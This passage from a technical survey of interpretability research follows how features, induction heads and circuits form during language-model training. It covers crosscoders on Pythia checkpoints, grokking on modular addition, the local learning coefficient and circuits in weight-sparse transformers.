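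The researchers also measured how the features share space. A feature's dimensionality is the squared length of its arrow divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every feature's arrow, including its own. In the two-neuron triangle, each arrow has length 1 and overlaps the other two by −0.5, so its dimensionality is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three features have a total dimensionality of 2, which equals the number of neurons. In Pythia, the total fell as training approached the turning point and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The researchers interpret this as the old features giving up space to the new ones. If so, the form of superposition that makes neurons hard to read develops largely after step 1,000, and an earlier checkpoint can't show the new features in a less tangled form.

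More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme found in varied contexts). Its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Classifying features by simple rules showed a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features that respond to a repeated sequence or a particular kind of context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

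To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ge and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on several tasks and then ablated them. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of the phrase "near the desk" came later. The most important feature changed several times during training. Removing a few tens of the top features destroyed performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Random sets of the same size had much less effect.

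The same test gave a weaker result for the indirect-object task. Removing the top features badly damaged the behaviour, but keeping only those features did not restore it. The researchers suggest that the task depends on interactions among many more features than the ones that distinguish the two names.

### Attention heads that change jobs

Attention heads are easier to follow through training than the features that crosscoders track in a layer's activations, because each head keeps its place in the network. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked several kinds of head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion for any one token.

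An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends from the second A to the B and makes another B more likely. Xu tested for induction heads with 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing one such repetition. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the B at least 50 times as much attention as other positions received on average.

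OLMo had two of its three final induction heads after 10 billion tokens, or 0.3% of its training, but did not have all three until the last checkpoint, after 3,048 billion. Pythia had two of its final three by 6 billion tokens, about 2% of its training, and all three by 80 billion. Xu concludes that people can find most of a final induction circuit before training ends.

That conclusion leaves out heads that qualify as induction heads early in training but not at the end. Xu compared each model's induction heads when they first appeared with those at the end of training. Of the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the average attention to 3 times or less, and they no longer pass the test in the finished model. Someone who studied that early checkpoint would have focused most on those two heads.

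The figures for OLMo are not quite consistent. Xu reports that it had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens and that none dropped out, yet the finished model has just three, including one that qualified as an induction head only at the end. The turnover is clearer in the other two models.

Xu then ablated the heads that had dropped out. In Pythia, removing them at the early checkpoint lowered accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model made no meaningful difference. By then they attended mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it was, a pattern known as an attention sink.

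One of OLMoE's early heads stopped attending to the token after the earlier A and began attending to the earlier A itself. It no longer passed the test for induction heads, but removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Finding the earlier occurrence is necessary for continuing the sequence, so the head had switched to another step in the same mechanism. Another OLMoE head had always attended to the earlier A and had never passed the induction test. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Both losses are large relative to the finished model's accuracy on these artificial sequences, which was only about 4–5%, but the measurements are noisy.

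Attention sinks developed much later than induction heads in OLMo. About 7% of its heads were attention sinks at 117 billion tokens, and 70% were at 264 billion, the next checkpoint tested. The share rose more gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. Xu tested only 8 to 10 checkpoints from a single training run of each model, so in another run OLMo's share might not jump as sharply, and a particular head might not develop the same way.

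A head's outputs can also change before its attention pattern does. Xu measured how many different directions each head's output used across the test sequences. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, when the head showed no sign of induction. The head passed the induction test only at 6.3 billion tokens. A reader could use such a rise to choose which heads to watch, but not to predict what they will do, since it also occurred in heads that later became attention sinks.

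Tracking what heads do may therefore be more useful than tracking individual heads. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) explain how a model learns to label sentences "foo" or "bar" from examples in its prompt. In their account, about twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence to its label. About ninety later heads then find the examples whose class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. Gao and Gao also study how this circuit emerges in checkpoints of OLMo-2. Three models from different developers used the same two steps, but different heads carried them out. If the same is true at different points in one training run, a description of the steps would stay correct longer than a list of heads. The parts of Li and Subramani's circuits in OLMo-2-1B varied more from one example to the next as training went on, which suggests that such a list can go out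 of date quickly.

### Errors that a shared dictionary can create

The penalty that makes a crosscoder sparse can also make a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. Suppose a feature contributes 5 units to the activations at one checkpoint and 1 unit at another. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of *s* units as *r* units, the loss at that checkpoint is (*s* − *r*)² + λ*r*, which is lowest when *r* = *s* − λ/2, or *r* = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 2, the coefficient that Bayazit and colleagues used, the crosscoder reconstructs the 5 as 4 and the 1 as 0. The feature's true share at the weaker checkpoint is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, but its share measured by relative decoder norm is 0.

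This error matters most when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Researchers first used crosscoders for such comparisons, before Bayazit and colleagues and Ge and colleagues applied them to the main stage of training. If a weak old feature looks absent from the original model, researchers may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning created it. Minder and colleagues wrote a 2025 paper on overcoming such sparsity artefacts in models tuned for chat. Tests that don't rely on a dictionary can also help. Gao and Gao report that the heads that retrieve labels in a raw model still do so after instruction training, so at least that mechanism was not new.

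Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which levels off for large contributions instead of growing with them. It doesn't shrink strong features as much, but weak ones can still be suppressed. The relative indirect effect doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it uses the same dictionary. If training the dictionary has shrunk a feature's arrow to zero at some checkpoint, removing the feature changes nothing there, so its estimated effect is zero.

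The opposite error, splitting one concept into several features, also occurs. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all respond to long passages of repeated text. Each existed only during its own stretch of training and vanished before or as another appeared. The model probably kept the concept throughout while its exact response changed a little, although the dictionary makes it look as if the model forgot and relearned the concept twice. Ge and colleagues call such cases rare, but larger dictionaries split the concept into more pieces, so the number of pieces partly reflects the size of the dictionary. Splitting might also explain the "man" feature in Bayazit's Pythia dictionary, whose shares were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The model probably had some use for the word at 4 billion tokens, and another feature may have covered it.

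The choice of checkpoints can matter even more. He et al. trained a crosscoder on Pythia-1B's readout, the final table of weights that turns the model's activations into a score for each possible next token. This crosscoder describes weights instead of activations but works in the same way. They grouped its features by how their decoder norms changed across checkpoints, and 24.1% were in a group that was strong early and then faded. When they retrained the crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, that group shrank to 0.02%.

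When He and colleagues looked at the original dictionary's features only from step 256 onward, 25.4% still counted as early and fading. Fading before step 256 therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two dictionaries, which covered the same model over the same period. The size of the dictionary and the strength of its penalty also changed the groups. Across dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the share of features that lasted throughout training ranged from less than 1% to 83%. Repeating the training with the same settings gave nearly the same result each time, so that check alone would not have revealed how much the groups depend on the settings.

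The timing was much more robust. In 20 of the 21 dictionaries trained on Pythia models, the readout's largest reorganisation fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, or roughly 1 to 3.5 billion tokens. This fits the start of feature formation around step 1,000, the rise in accuracy on agreement before 4 billion tokens, and the appearance of Pythia's induction heads between 1 and 6 billion. The methods behind these results differ enough that an early change in Pythia is fairly certain, but how many features appear, fade or last is much less certain.

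Even some of the dates are uncertain, because most tests depend on the model's outputs. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that by step 512 a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model's choice of verb was still at chance, because its readout didn't yet turn that information into the right answer. The relative indirect effect has the same weakness, since it measures changes in the model's answers. A share of 0.00 at 1 billion tokens may mean that a feature was absent, or that the readout couldn't yet express it. But a slow readout can't explain why the preposition detector became important so late, because the feature's share was still only 0.01 at 4 billion tokens, when the readout had already largely reorganised.

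### How much work checkpoints save a reader

A crosscoder that covers many checkpoints is very large. The largest one that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as the model itself. People would read descriptions of its features rather than its weights, but at five seconds each, reading all 98,304 descriptions would still take almost six days without a break.

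A crosscoder's shared numbering saves a lot of reading compared with separate dictionaries for each checkpoint. Thirty-two dictionaries of the same size would contain more than 3 million features and take about six months to read. With a crosscoder, a person can read each description once and use the decoder norms to see when it applies. Because most features last a long time after they form, a reader who knows one checkpoint can focus on what changed before the next. For a single task, the ten most important features at each of three checkpoints have at most 30 descriptions in total, which a person can read in a few minutes.

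However, most of that last saving comes from ranking the features by importance, which researchers can do with the final checkpoint alone. The history adds the order in which the features appeared and a contrast between one stage and the next, which sometimes helps researchers understand the finished model. For example, Xu tested the OLMoE head that had stopped looking like an induction head only after seeing that it had once been one of the strongest. But the model has just 256 heads, and removing each in turn from the final checkpoint would have revealed that head's importance without any history.

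None of these studies tested whether people predict a finished model's behaviour better after studying its checkpoints. A fair test would give two groups equal time, one with only the final model and the other with its checkpoints as well. Without such a test, the case for checkpoints rests on examples such as the OLMoE head, which have to be weighed against the time a reader could spend on features and heads that disappear before training ends.

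Dates can also rule out some explanations of how a mechanism formed. OLMo had induction heads when it had almost no attention sinks, so it can't have needed many sinks to develop those heads. Dates are much weaker evidence for a cause. Features for plural nouns appear before features for the end of a phrase, but dates alone can't establish whether the later features need the earlier ones or are just rarer or harder to learn.

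Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the training. He and colleagues trained small models, with 31 million weights, that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Making the readout learn four times as fast moved the peak of its typical feature from step 64 to step 32, and making it learn a quarter as fast moved the peak to step 128. The final losses were almost the same. Gao and Gao trained a small transformer that developed the same parts as their circuit in the larger models, including a gate that keeps the model from retrieving a label until one has repeated. The gate formed only when the training penalised retrieval.

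## Experiments that follow a mechanism as it forms

Researchers who train their own models can change the data, the architecture or the loss and see whether a mechanism still forms. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2022 and 2023, and most used models that were small even for the time.

### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

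The model soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations of the finished model. The model places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the model does with the identity

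cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and the matching one for sine. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With *k* = 14, an answer too high by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, and 112/113 of a turn is almost a full turn. The model used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer too high by 8 scores about 1.4.

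The explanation passed strict tests. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the model's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas that each use one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. By these tests, most of the network is legible at the level of individual parts.

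### Reading checkpoints with the finished model's key

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues computed two progress measures on the checkpoints. Restricted loss is the model's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the model's loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed from its output, so it rises as the model stops relying on memorised answers.

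| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Stays high | Falls | Falls on training questions only |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat on both sets |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly on unseen questions |

The circuit formed well before accuracy jumped. The researchers attribute the jump to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. When they trained models without weight decay or a similar limit, grokking did not occur.

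In this experiment, often cited to show what checkpoints can reveal, the researchers decoded the finished model first and used what they found to interpret the earlier checkpoints. At epoch 5,000, the loss on unseen questions showed no sign that anything was happening. The researchers had found the algorithm partly because the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, and that concentration increased sharply only during cleanup. The mechanism was probably harder to recognise while it was forming than afterwards.

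Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures can't predict when a jump will happen. The measures also don't transfer easily between tasks. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a good indicator for addition is how few frequencies dominate, while a good one for multiplication is whether sines or cosines dominate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of frequencies from random weights in two-layer networks to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the parts that happen to start with favourable weights come to dominate.

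### Induction heads and a sudden gain

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's much broader ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Of the 34 transformers they studied, those with more than one layer improved abruptly. The difference in loss was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there. The nat is the usual unit of loss, and a difference of 0.4 means giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same period of training.

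The change was visible in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

But the models might have just learned to combine layers, which would help induction heads and other mechanisms alike. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to record which token came before each one. They let a head mix the key of each token (the list of numbers by which heads find it) with the key of the token before:

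new *kⱼ* = *s* × *kⱼ* + (1 − *s*) × *kⱼ₋₁*

where the model learns *s*, a number between 0 and 1. This makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never gain much in-context learning, now gained it, and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their full-scale models and had only 15 checkpoints of each, and they describe that evidence as correlational. They also warn that the mechanisms could change later even if the measured ability stays constant. Xu's finding that some induction heads in public models later take on other functions makes this warning more plausible.

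Later experiments with tiny models help explain why the change is abrupt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the circuit to two numbers, which measure how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token and how strongly the second layer looks for a match. When both are near zero, the loss barely changes, presumably because neither step is much use without the other. When both reach about 1, the loss falls steeply to a second flat region. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that only three directions in a simplified model's weight space account for the head's emergence. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time.

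Intervening on checkpoints can also reveal what a part of the model did earlier in training but no longer does. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) blocked the direct path from a small model's first-layer heads to its output. This lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but earlier in training those heads had reduced the loss through that path.

### Suppressing a syntactic structure

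Removing a part from a finished model tests whether the model needs it now, but researchers have to prevent the part from forming to test whether the model needed it to learn something else. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This syntactic attention appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model improved at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

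The researchers then added a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ∑γ(*i*, *j*)

The sum covers pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the strongest attention weight between the words in a pair. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs at step 100,000. Random guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

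| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. Penalising it during training gives better evidence than ablation alone because, as they point out, removing a structure from a finished model may harm performance even if the model no longer really uses it. But the penalised models still did well above chance, so they learned some grammar another way. The penalty also discourages heads from attending to grammatical neighbours for any other purpose, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

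It also mattered when the suppression ended. With syntactic attention suppressed, the model developed another strategy at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that transition produced the worst models, and after the transition the usual spike in syntactic attention no longer occurred. Brief early suppression had a small benefit, which was no longer statistically significant after longer training.

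The last row of the table shows that rewarding a pattern that people find easy to interpret raised the loss more than penalising it did. This is a reason for caution when training models to be legible. Chen and colleagues suggest that structures simple enough for people to recognise can crowd out better ones if they form too early.

### Complexity as a guide to stages

Progress measures require researchers to know the mechanism already, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) can measure a solution's complexity without that knowledge. The settings near a checkpoint's weights whose loss is at most ε higher fill a volume *V*(ε). As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC (not the λ in the training losses above).

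Suppose a network has two weights and the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is *w*₁² and the second weight has no effect, they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A low LLC means many changes to the weights make no difference, so the solution is simpler than you would expect from the number of weights.

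Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, make many small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate of the LLC. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't at one, but they report stable estimates throughout training.

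A theory of Bayesian inference gives a reason to expect learning to happen in stages. After *n* training examples, Bayesian inference favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly *n* × loss + λ log *n*, where λ measures the solution's complexity. For example, it favours a simple solution with loss 0.5 and λ = 10 over a complex one with loss 0.4 and λ = 50 until about 3,200 examples, then favours the complex one. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy.

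One study tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and treated each plateau in the curve as a boundary between stages.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed, and the LLC fell |
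| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read and write along shared directions before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed. This is the best example here of checkpoints revealing a mechanism's early form, although the researchers already knew what an induction circuit looks like.

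Researchers can use the LLC to decide when to look, but they still have to work out what changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in the LLC, and they haven't established that changes in it cause changes in structure or behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched these transitions to known events only after training and have not yet predicted one in advance. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to models that learn from rewards. The paper predicts that these models will move from simple strategies that miss much of the available reward to complex ones that miss little.

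### Why models learn features with no immediate use

A reader who asks what a feature does may find that it doesn't help to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, published in March, explain how such features arise. They split each training update exactly into three parts:

- Direct learning strengthens a feature because it helps to predict the next token.
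- Pre-caching strengthens it because attention heads at later positions use it.
- Circuit sharing strengthens it because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears in others.

They tested the last two by training models without them. To prevent pre-caching, they stopped errors on later tokens from adjusting what the model computes at earlier ones. One toy task required a model to find which tokens most often follow "A" in a random sequence. Models trained without pre-caching couldn't learn it, because their training didn't reinforce recording that the previous token was "A" for later use.

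A second experiment used a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models are known to track the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The intervals for pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) were both above zero. In a third experiment, on children's stories, the loss was 3.29 without pre-caching and 2.53 with it, but linear probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the activations about as well in both cases.

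Here we can learn something from the training history that we can't learn from the finished model's next prediction. But Rofin and colleagues first had to find the features in the finished model. They then retrained the model from the same random start, with the data in the same order, and measured how far each update moved a feature toward its final form. They say this takes too much compute for large models. For Gemma 2 2B, they could only remove features from the finished model and compare the effects on the next token with the effects on later tokens.

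### Training data chosen to help a circuit form

If researchers understand how a circuit forms, they should be able to make it form faster. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tried this with the induction circuit in *What Should Data Teach?* (September 2026). They divide the circuit's work into recording the previous token, finding a match and copying what followed. They used a smaller model, with 350 million weights, to estimate which training examples most affected the parts that find matches. They then moved those examples into the first 1.2 billion tokens of a larger model's training, keeping the overall training text the same.

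The larger model had 1.485 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Its final perplexity (another way to express loss, where lower is better) was 12.503, compared with 12.558 for a model that saw the same text in the ordinary order. It reached the ordinary model's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens. The ordinary model improved by less than 0.4% over its last 18 billion tokens, so even a tiny difference in perplexity corresponds to many tokens of training. Each ordering had only one full-length run. In three shorter comparisons, which stopped at 3 billion tokens, the reordered data lowered perplexity by 1.0% to 1.6%.

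In another comparison, the researchers selected examples using checkpoints of the small model, taken either while the circuit was forming or at the end of training. After 1.2 billion tokens, the examples chosen during formation gave a perplexity 2.6% lower, though again from one run of each kind. The forming circuit therefore contained useful information about how to build it that the finished circuit did not. But an algorithm extracted that information, and the experiment didn't test whether it helped anyone understand the circuit. The highest-scoring heads also changed as the circuit formed, and none of the top heads in an early scan were among the top heads at the end.

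### Whether mechanisms are easier to understand while forming

The claim holds best for induction heads. Their steps develop in a recognisable order, the change is large enough to show up in the loss, and researchers can intervene on one step at a time. The researchers also knew what to look for, because the same team had described induction heads in finished two-layer models before the 2022 study. The claim seems false for modular addition, because the memorised answers were still present while the circuit was forming, and the finished model was cleaner.

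Most of what a large model learns probably changes its overall loss too little to notice. Suppose a model suddenly learns each of 1,000 skills, and each skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. Each jump then lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 nats, and if the jumps come at different times, the curve looks smooth. Olsson and colleagues similarly note that learning arithmetic would make only a tiny change in the loss curve. Rofin and colleagues cite 2025 research by Mircea and colleagues, who propose that the updates from different examples can also cancel out and slow learning. They also cite Kangaslahti and colleagues, who look for hidden jumps by grouping examples whose loss changes in similar ways. This can separate overlapping changes, but someone still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

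Toy tasks avoid this problem because there is usually only one circuit to find. They show that a mechanism can form gradually behind a sudden jump, but not how often this happens in large models. Even small networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings led to different circuits, and that networks with a single MLP layer used about half as many frequencies as the size of the clock. That would be about 56 frequencies for a clock of 113, while Nanda's transformer used five.

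## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

If the training settings can change which circuit a network forms, researchers may be able to choose settings that produce circuits people can read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced nearly all of each model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They reasoned that the model would then have too few connections to spread a concept over many parts or use more neurons for it than necessary.

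People have been removing weights from trained networks since about 1990, mostly to make them smaller and faster, though some later did it to make them legible. One project deleted most of the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits and drew all the arithmetic that was left. The drawing showed that the network always gives the digit 2 a score of −2.39, so only the other digits' scores depend on the image, and that blank rows at the top of the image raise the score for 7. Such a drawing leaves nothing out, but it quickly becomes unreadable as networks grow. Others made only a network's final layer sparse, or found circuits in ordinary language models that were too large to read. Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights across the whole model during training, so the model had to learn to work within that limit.

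### Training under the limit

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and use 2,048 numbers, called channels, for each token's residual stream. They were trained on Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

Each training step begins with an ordinary update to all the weights. The program then keeps the weights farthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has six weights and is limited to two nonzero ones. If the update leaves them at 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7, 0.02 and 0.1, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The next update still computes a slope for the four weights at zero, so one of them can return if it ends up farther from zero than one of the two that were kept. Training therefore determines which connections the model has as well as how strong they are.

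Training starts with a fully dense model, and the permitted number of nonzero weights, L0, falls steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This gradual tightening helped only when the researchers also made the updates larger as L0 fell. A smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which they tested in a small language-modelling task, gave slightly worse models at every level of sparsity.

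In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A standard GPT-2 design with 8 layers and 2,048 channels has about 400 million weights, not counting its token embeddings, so about 400,000 would be nonzero. A person reading one of these per second, without breaks, would finish in less than five days.

The researchers relaxed the sparsity in some places. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the chance that it stops working altogether. A mild limit on activations lets about a quarter of them be nonzero. The models also have a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, ten times the 400,000 weights above. But each entry has an obvious meaning, and the rest of the model doesn't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

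### Isolating a circuit for each task

To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens in Python code. For example, it has to decide whether a file name suggests opening the file for reading or writing, or whether a loop needs "in" because it starts with "for" or a colon because it starts with "while". For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

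A circuit here consists of nodes joined by edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

Their pruning program gives every node a switch, controlled by a number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the program fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data. The program adjusts all the switches at once to minimise

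task loss + *c* × number of nodes kept

where *c* is the price of keeping a node. A switch has no useful slope, because moving τ from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. At the end, it looks for the fewest nodes that bring the task loss down to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Good settings for this search are hard to find, and the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

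Unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, these circuits have to work for every prompt in a task, and they include the channels that determine which tokens an attention head attends to.

Even a small circuit may be hard for a person to understand, so Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits from two models by hand. They spent about a researcher-day on each, which included removing useless nodes that the program had left in and testing their descriptions of the circuit by changing activations. They chose these three circuits because they looked simple.

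### Closing a string

In the first task, a string opens with (' or (" and the model has to close it with ') or "). The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. The model's input table writes (' to one residual channel and (" to another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these into two new channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for (" and negative for (', so it records the type.
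3. In a later layer, an attention head finds the opening quote with the detector channel and copies the type to the last token.
4. A positive value there raises the score of ") and a negative one raises the score of ').

The third step depends on how attention works. The last token has a number called a query, and every earlier token has a key, by which the head finds it, and a value, which the head copies. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score *s*, and gives each token a share of its attention proportional to *eˢ*. Suppose the query is 8 and the detector is 1 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. The opening quote's share is then proportional to *e*⁸, or about 2,981, while every other token's share is proportional to 1. If there are 50 other tokens, the opening quote gets 98% of the attention. With a type of +1 for double quotes and −1 for single quotes, the head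 outputs 0.98 or −0.98, and the model closes the string correctly. (These numbers are made up, but the steps are the real ones.)

This explanation treats the query as a constant. Fixing the query at one value on all kinds of training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The simplification therefore loses less than a fifth of what the query contributes.

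They also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing outside the task. One node near the end of the circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings throughout the training data, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this node because it is unusually clean and say others are less so.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that, with so few connections to follow, someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would matter more than the circuit's small size, because researchers would no longer depend on choosing the right behaviours to study.

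### Counting brackets

The second task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit first marks each open bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then attends evenly to all the tokens so far, which averages the marks into an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. If this estimate is above a threshold, a head in layer 4 writes a signal for "close a nested list".

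An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. The table illustrates the expected problem with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray open bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |
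| Nested list with a long row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the model. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model write two brackets after a flat list. When they made nested lists longer, the unpruned model began to write one bracket instead of two, and the errors tracked the falling activation of the channel that holds the average. This is the best evidence in the study that the circuits are legible, because the researchers correctly predicted mistakes on inputs that were not used for pruning.

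Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may count in the same way, but many other mechanisms would also get worse as lists grow longer.

The short explanation of this circuit leaves out a head in layer 3 that also writes to the channel holding the average. Its output closely tracks that of the head in layer 2, so the researchers removed it and increased the earlier head's output to compensate. To check that they weren't hiding anything, they replaced the later head's output with a multiple of the earlier one's, which raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the later head's output. They warn that this kind of rescaling can conceal superposition if people use it freely.

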